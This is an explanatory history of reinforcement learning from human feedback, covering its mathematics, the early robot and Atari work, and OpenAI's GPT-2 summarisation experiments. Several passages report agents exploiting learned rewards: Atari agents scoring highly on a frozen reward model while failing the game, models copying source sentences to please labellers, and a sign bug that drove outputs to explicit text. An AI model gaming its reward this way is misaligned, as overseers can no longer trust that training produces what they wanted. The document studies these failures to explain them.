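# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how language models came to be trained on human preferences

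## Training a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. People compare outputs, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots and began applying it to text in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used it to produce InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all been trained with some form of it.

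### Predicting text and following instructions

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learning" may become "learn" and "-ing"), and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

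Here π stands for the model and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the answer. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Pretraining sets those probabilities. The network begins with random parameters, and training adjusts them to make the actual next token in a huge body of text as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log π over all the tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains each next token. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field.

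Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which is not quite what a user wants. Suppose someone types "Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old." On the web, that line may well appear in a list of essay questions, so another essay question would be a good prediction of what comes next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trace made-up facts, toxic text and ignored instructions to this gap between predicting text and doing what the user wants. They add that making a model bigger does not in itself close the gap.

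### Imitating written answers

The obvious remedy is to show the model good answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labellers (people paid to write or compare outputs for training) write answers to a set of prompts, and training continues on those answers with the same kind of loss as before. This works well enough that the standard RLHF recipe begins with it.

Supervised fine-tuning requires people who can write many thousands of correct answers, and Zeng and colleagues note that such demonstrations usually cost more to collect than comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training loss, which maximises the likelihood of human text, also does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

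For example, suppose the labeller's summary reads "The train leaves at nine." If the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.1 and "departs" a higher one, the loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The loss is the same if the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.1 and "ten" a higher one, even though only the second error gets the time wrong.

Stiennon and colleagues list two further problems. The loss rewards the model for imitating every demonstration, including careless ones. Also, during training the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, which can make its output worse.

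### Judging instead of writing

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asks whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to choose between a good example and a bad one, and then shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people could pick a favourite, but fewer could write a better poem themselves.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Their example was a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the underlying assumption explicit: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where there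 is little to evaluate apart from the answer itself, so judging it takes about as much work as answering. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to devise.

A judgement can be a score or a comparison. Scores carry more detail, but one person may give a seven where another would give a five, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested both methods in seven experiments on Amazon's crowdwork platform. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

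| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
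| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no true answer, so "error" for those tasks means the rate at which participants disagreed with one another. Comparing was always faster and did better on every task, but the size of its advantage varied a lot. It was almost zero for the taglines, probably the closest task in the list to judging a chatbot's prose. Shah and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution. A comparison yields only one bit of information, so comparisons are better overall only where their noise is low enough to make up for that.

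Later studies with expert judges also found more agreement when people compared items than when they judged them one at a time, though the gain again varied. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or simply chose the better of two. For English-to-German, agreement rose from 0.235 with one translation at a time to 0.359 with two side by side, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.240 when the translators simply chose, which is the usual task in RLHF. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gap. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, and each expert both rated and compared the same works. Agreement was 0.795 for rankings derived from comparisons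 and 0.697 for those derived from ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that people's ratings of model answers often conflict with their direct rankings of the same answers. In 500 comparisons, people ranked the two answers as equal 30.9% of the time, while their ratings were equal 40.8% of the time. The preferences a model learns therefore depend partly on whether people are asked to rate answers or rank them.

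### Policy, reward and expected reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it tries, without giving it correct answers to copy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the outcome is better. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The policy is more or less random at first, but over many trials, training raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward.

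A language model is already a policy in this sense, since it gives every possible answer a probability. The RLHF setting is simpler than the textbook one, where each action changes the situation for the next. As Lambert describes it, a prompt comes from a dataset, the whole answer counts as one action, the answer gets one reward, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, which gives one payout per pull. The model still writes token by token, but a single reward for the whole answer doesn't show which sentence earned it. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, rewarded only the finished summary.

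The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, meaning the average reward over the answers that the policy would give:

J(π) = E(r(x, y)), with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(· | x)

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards 3, 1 and −1, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected reward is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected reward rises to 1.8. The policy can learn to favor the best answer without anyone having written it, as long as that answer turns up among its attempts and gets a good score. This is how reinforcement learning can train a model to give better answers than the demonstrations it learned from.

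A thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but no one knows how to write a formula for the quality of a summary or a piece of advice. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy for that formula. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons how to score any answer.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers supply choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

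P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one player will beat the other.

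The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived by assuming that a labeller perceives each answer's score plus some random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses Gaussian noise instead.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The scores then also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If response A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, labellers should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

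The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give 73%, as do scores of 103 and 102. Comparisons therefore cannot fix a zero point, and because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own zero. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations average 0. Zhao and colleagues wanted meaningful scores on a scale from 1 to 5, so they needed ratings as well. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and took the order from the comparisons.

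The model simplifies how people choose, sometimes severely. It treats the outcome as practically certain when the difference in reward is large enough, but people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random.

Disagreement between people is harder for the model to represent. If half of the labellers firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is 0, the same as if all of them were indifferent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the model for most of their analysis but concede that it is not a reasonable assumption for data pooled across labellers.

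Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, also question why the Bradley-Terry model should work for preference data. It is normally used to rank players in games, whereas in preference data only a small number of answers are compared with each other, so it is not obvious that the model should carry over. They prove that reward models built on deep networks converge under it. This gives the practice a stronger theoretical basis, but does not make a single score represent a divided group of people any more accurately.

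### Measuring how far a model has moved

Preference training starts from a model that already writes well, and whoever runs it needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from that starting point, a frozen copy known as the reference model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer that the policy would give, and find the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of that number over all the policy's answers:

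D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over every possible answer y

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on their order.

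The KL penalty in RLHF subtracts from the reward a multiple of a KL divergence in which the policy is the first distribution. Zeng and colleagues show that SFT amounts to minimising a KL divergence in which the distribution of human answers comes first. The average is then over the answers people write, and the loss is high wherever the model gives one of those answers almost no probability. The model therefore has to give some probability to every demonstration, including the careless ones, which is the mathematical side of the complaint about them.

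### The three steps and the wider family

Put together, the recipe that InstructGPT made standard runs as follows.

1. Labellers write demonstrations, and SFT trains the pretrained model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt, labellers compare them, and a reward model learns to predict the choices.
3. The policy answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the expected reward, less the KL penalty. In the first language models of this kind the algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

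Developers have since added many more stages and rounds, but these three remain the core.

Strictly, RLHF means the last two steps together, training a reward model on human comparisons and then training a policy to score well on it. Preference optimisation is the broader term for any method that trains a model on comparisons, with or without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For example, direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, much as one would train a classifier.

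Swamy and colleagues note that academic, industrial and open-source studies keep finding that two-stage methods, which train a reward model first, outperform methods that train the policy directly on preference data. The reason is not obvious, because a reward model can lose information from that data but cannot add any. They prove that under idealised conditions, including reward models and policies that can express the same functions, both approaches end at the same policy.

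After testing several explanations on a summarisation task, they favour one that resembles the original case for asking people to judge. For many problems a good judge is simpler than a good writer, so a network can learn the judge more easily from the same data. They claim only that, of the explanations they considered, this one has the least evidence against it.

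## Before language models: rewards learned from comparisons, 2008–2018

Researchers trained robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements for about a decade before they trained language models this way, and for much the same reason. Nobody knows how to write a good reward function for scrambling an egg, and a rough one often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The early systems learned from human judgements, but only on small problems.

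### The precursors

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent (a system that acts in an environment) and signal approval or disapproval of its moves. The agent learned to predict this signal and always chose the move with the highest predicted approval. It did not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the person had already considered each move's long-term effects.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while a competing program took 120 games to reach 50. But the best programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. The method also relied on 22 hand-chosen features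 of the board and on moves slow enough for a person to react to. Another difficulty was that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same move can earn less praise later.

Rankings depend less than ratings on how strict the trainer feels. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) used them to train robots meant for swarms, where an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The robot completes a run, the expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the software fits a score to the rankings. The score is a weighted sum of the time spent in each situation that the robot's sensors and motors can distinguish. The software then searches for a policy that scores well and differs from the earlier ones, which the robot tries next. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 runs on average, compared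 with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences without learning a score.

A follow-up by the same team, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), chose each new run partly for how useful the expert's verdict on it would be. After about 15 rankings, it matched a method that started from an expert's demonstration. In both papers, a fixed rule stood in for the expert, and the tasks were small. Ranking whole runs is also slow, and Akrour and colleagues suspected that an expert might be reacting to just one fragment of a run.

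Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead showed an expert pairs of short trajectory fragments that began from the same state. They assumed that the expert preferred whichever fragment was closer to a target policy, and they inferred that policy from the answers. Choosing the questions well sometimes helped a lot. On a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, 50 selected questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. However, the method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and the answers again came from a program.

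### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined most of these ideas in 2017 and applied them to much harder tasks, with real people answering. Their system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run at the same time without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
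2. Software picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a labeller.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the labeller's comparisons.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The labeller chose the better clip, called it a tie, or answered "can't tell", and the software discarded the "can't tell" pairs. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, while with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in step with clip length. Short clips let the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues' later experiments, which used whole runs, for less than ten times as much human time.

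Labellers compare whole clips, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step. The reward model therefore scores every step, and the sum of those scores over a clip is the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is −log of the probability the formula gives to the labeller's choice, and a tie counts as half a vote for each clip. With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller picks the first clip and 1.31 if the labeller picks the second.

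Assuming that 10% of answers are random changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This matters most when a labeller makes a mistake. If the totals differ by 10 and the labeller presses the wrong key, the loss under the plain formula is about 10, and training would distort the reward model to fit that mistake. With the adjustment, the loss for a single comparison cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

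Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show labellers, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeller's choice, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This assumes that an answer is more useful where the models disagree, although the team called it a crude approximation to the value of a question.

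### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that an episode had ended, because ending an episode whenever the robot fell over would have revealed part of the goal. For comparison, they ran the same method with synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with more reward under the hidden function.

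On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels beat synthetic ones on a four-legged robot called Ant. Labellers had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped more than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

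Atari was harder. Labellers made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the results varied:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, synthetic labels nearly got there but learned more slowly. With human labels, the Q\*bert agent never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.
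- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a lot but never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning, even with synthetic labels.
- In Enduro, a driving game, human labels beat the ordinary algorithm. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, but labellers rewarded any progress towards passing them.

A given number of human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, though this comparison is rough because each result with human labels came from a single run. The labellers also had written instructions on what counted as good play, and for most tasks these instructions closely matched the true reward. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal someone has already spelled out, which is easier than conveying one nobody can put into words.

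The backflip came closer to the harder case. The researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the video game Enduro to stay level with the traffic. No reward function existed for these behaviours, so the results are shown in videos rather than measured by a score.

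People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. For an Atari game, the team estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and five hours of labelling, at the US minimum wage, cost about $36. Labelling no longer cost much more than computing, so cutting the number of labels further would not have saved much.

### Why the labels have to keep coming

To see which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using synthetic labels. On the robotics tasks, single frames were much less useful than clips. Training on comparisons also worked much better than training on exact scores on these tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Choosing questions by disagreement made results worse on some tasks.

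The most important test used only comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. This is probably because clips from early in training show many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model trained on them can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no labeller has judged, and training then maximises a reward that captures only part of the goal.

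Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether having a full set of labels from the start would solve this. For each game, they froze the finished reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

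The frozen reward model had worked well for the agent it was trained alongside. A new agent takes a different route through the game and can come across errors in the reward model that the first agent never met, or that labellers corrected at the time. With fresh labels, an exploit appears in the clips as soon as it becomes common, labellers mark it down, and the next update to the reward model removes the incentive. This is the main argument for collecting labels during training.

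The labels need not arrive instantly. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human labellers, a new batch came in about every six hours. The agents sometimes exploited the reward model for a while, especially when labels were noisy, but the researchers found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. This is good evidence for Atari, where a labeller can easily see that an agent is playing badly. New labels help less if the exploit also looks good to the labeller.

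### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons have two other weaknesses, which were the original subject of Ibarz and colleagues' paper. They provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, and they cannot reward a behaviour that the agent never produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must pass a long series of obstacles before it scores anything, so a labeller has little basis for preferring one early clip to another.

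The team therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player and then improved it with comparisons, much as language model developers later ran SFT before reinforcement learning. In some experiments, the software also created comparisons automatically by marking the expert's clip as better than the agent's. The full schedule used 6,800 labels per game.

Combining demonstrations with human comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outperformed the human expert in two, Pong and Enduro. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but they worsened results in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly.

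Most of these runs used synthetic labels, and human labels usually did about as well or worse. Some of the gap came from mistakes, which affected 5–10% of human labels, and the rest came from labellers trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In these games the reward model did learn what the labellers rewarded, but that differed from what the game rewarded.

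### Reward modelling as a route to alignment

Safety was part of the motivation from the start. Christiano and colleagues cited concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values, and thought that communicating people's real objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards preventing this. In the long run, they wanted learning from human preferences to be no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that developers of powerful systems would not have to settle for simple goals that are easier to write down.

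In 2018, Leike and colleagues turned this hope into a research agenda called reward modelling. They separated learning what to achieve, through a reward model, from learning how to achieve it, through a policy. If people can understand the reward model, they can check what the agent is being trained to do. Developers can also swap in a better learning algorithm without collecting feedback about the goal again.

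Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would penalise harmful side effects, resistance to being switched off, cheating when unsupervised and every other behaviour that the user would object to, so that one method would deal with the whole class of problems. To show that this was possible in principle, they imagined a reward that an agent receives only if its entire history of behaviour is acceptable. If acceptable behaviour is possible at all, an agent that maximised this reward perfectly would behave acceptably, so a suitable reward function exists. But a network may not be able to learn that function from a realistic number of labels, and training may not find the best policy for it. Leike and colleagues were also unsure whether agents could be kept from exploiting the reward model, and called this possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

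They also proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results people cannot judge on their own. In this method, agents trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a user would first train assistants to summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar, then use their help to judge each novel. If the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, training may change that aspect in any direction. Nobody knew whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round to the next or die out. A commenter under the Alignment Forum post *New safety research agenda* pointed out that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively.

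Leike and colleagues stressed that their agenda was a list of questions to investigate and that carrying it out would not guarantee alignment. They considered one agent serving one user and left open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh one person's against another's.

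## The first language models trained on comparisons, 2019–2021

In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano moved the method from games to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had pretrained on web pages. They gave it four tasks. In two of them it continued a book excerpt with about a sentence of its own, and labellers wanted the continuation to be happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

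The style tasks needed very few labels. The summaries went wrong, and the reasons changed how OpenAI worked with labellers afterwards.

### Choosing the best of four

For each prompt, a labeller read four outputs and picked the best. Reading a Reddit post takes a while, and a choice among four outputs gives more information per reading than a choice between two. The team had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but these were inconsistent, as scores often are.

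The reward model's loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four:

P(labeller picks b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula gives the first a 48% chance of being chosen. As before, training minimises −log of the probability given to the output that was actually chosen.

Scoring text requires some knowledge of language, so the team started the reward model as a copy of the language model and gave it a new output layer that produces a single number. They rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the original model's outputs.

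### The KL penalty

A policy trained on those scores alone can drift into any text that the reward model happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on a different reward, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, ρ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The average penalty over the policy's outputs is β times the KL divergence of π from ρ.

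Suppose an output scores 2.0 and the logarithm of the ratio is 6, so the policy is about 400 times as likely to write it as the reference model. With β = 0.1 the reward is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and with β = 0.03 it is 2.0 − 0.18 = 1.82. A plainer output that scores 1.5 and is equally likely under both models has no penalty, so its reward is 1.5 at either β. Training favours the plainer output when β = 0.1 and the first output when β = 0.03.

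The penalty stops the policy from settling on one output. Suppose the reference model gives a cheerful sentence a log-probability of −40. A policy that wrote this sentence every time would give it a log-probability of 0, so the log-ratio would be 40. At β = 0.1, the deduction would be 4 points, which is large when most of the original outputs score between −2 and 2.

The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text that labellers have judged. The reward model's scores are less reliable on other kinds of text, and a policy can exploit the errors, as the Atari agents did when their reward model was frozen. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal. Labellers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

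To see what happens without the penalty for straying from the reference model, the team trained a policy without it, replacing the labellers with a program that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For three unrelated excerpts, the policy produced the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The program's average score for such text corresponded to a 99.97% chance of being positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not make up for the missing penalty, and the policy still produced gibberish.

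The right β depends on the task, and the team fixed it at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. For the style tasks, they instead chose a target divergence, 10 for happiness and 6 for description, and software raised β slightly when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it slightly when it was below. The team then used PPO to train the policy on two million sampled outputs. The policy that exactly maximises this reward has a simple formula, which later became the starting point for DPO.

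### Happy sentences and copied summaries

Five thousand labels were enough to train GPT-2 to continue text in a happier or more descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 labels brought no improvement beyond what chance could explain. Labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time. Pretraining may explain why so few labels were enough, since earlier work had shown that a language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples.

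The team collected 60,000 labels for summaries. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The table combines the counts in the paper and in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries from each model and dataset.

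| Summaries from | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | not judged | not judged |

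Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down false statements but did not mention copying, and the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into something untrue. On this reading, the labellers roughly followed their instructions.

That does not explain why labellers also preferred copied text to accurate summaries written by people. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. OpenAI's explanation was that labellers want to work fast, and can do so by picking whichever summary copies the source. They can spot a copied sentence at a glance, but have to read the post carefully to check a paraphrase. Consistent with this, labellers slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the source, to the trained model's, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

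The way the team collected labels made the problem hard to catch. Labels arrived throughout training, as in the Atari work, and the labelling company Scale AI typically had about 30 minutes to return each one. By the time its checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's choices. Agreement was also low. When choosing the best of four options, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

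The labellers had some reason to prefer copied news text. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found that their much better trained labellers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. They examined the 20 cases out of 143 where the preference was strongest. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, probably because it had been written for readers who had already seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The news dataset was therefore partly responsible for the 2019 result.

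### A reversed sign

During the 2019 project, a bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore maximised −r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ), which pushed the policy towards the lowest-scoring text while keeping it close to natural language.

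The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. Because the reward was reversed, each low rating raised the reward for such text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training when they see it go wrong, similar to the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory halt the production line.

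A robot trained on a faulty reward usually just flails. Here, the KL penalty kept the language model's outputs fluent, as intended, while the faulty reward pushed them towards the worst text the labellers could identify.

### Closer work with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, built like OpenAI's newer GPT-3. The policy started from a model already trained to summarise with SFT. Labellers now compared two summaries at a time. The team collected their choices in large batches and, between batches, retrained on all the choices gathered so far. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this schedule because it leaves time to check the labels and lets engineers fix one part of the system at a time.

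The team made a larger change in how it treated the labellers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. New labellers practised on a shared set of examples, and for some examples they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. Before reading a post, they wrote down how they interpreted each summary, which exposed ambiguities that people tend to miss once they have read the post.

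In a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so the labellers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, as intended. Stiennon and colleagues warned that researchers' opinions would be a poor standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

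The models no longer relied on copying from the post to produce summaries that people preferred. After training on human comparisons, 46% of the word pairs in the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

### Better than the summaries people wrote

The team collected 64,832 comparisons and measured each model by how often labellers preferred its summary to the one written by the post's author. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only by SFT, won 43%. For this task, training on feedback helped more than a tenfold increase in size. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70% of the time.

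Part of the gain came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the labeller's choice from which system wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the result if both summaries were equally long. With this correction, the larger model's 70% fell to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over SFT.

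Beating the post's author is a modest standard, since Reddit users often summarise their own posts carelessly. Labellers gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the larger model's summaries and only 23% of those by the posts' authors. The researchers did not test whether spending the same money on better demonstrations would have improved the summaries as much. Labelling took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year.

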